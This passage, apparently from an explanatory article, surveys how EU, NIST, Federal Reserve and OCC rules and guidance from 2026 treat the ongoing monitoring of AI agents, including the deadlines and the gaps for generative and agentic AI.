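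However, the rule that decides which systems are high-risk is among the postponed parts, so a company probably does not owe these duties until that rule applies. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans. A company with a high-risk agent should probably get legal advice now and have its monitoring working by December 2027.

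In the United States, NIST's report sets no requirements. It lists difficulties, including detecting drift, setting a baseline and determining who is responsible for monitoring. Its open questions include "What is the right cadence for monitoring?" A company that can estimate its losses can partly answer that question with the square-root formula.

Banks have detailed guidance on models, but it leaves out agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks keep checking whether their models still perform as expected, including models bought from vendors who won't reveal the code. It also recommends considering anything that could affect several models at once, which is the problem with the 35 agents. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic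 AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance therefore covers a bank's ordinary statistical credit model but not an agent that explains loan terms to customers.

The guidance is also not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the US national bank regulator, says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC also announced a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The Financial Express reported in June 2026 that regulators were scrutinising AI at financial companies more closely, but noted that such a request creates no new rules.
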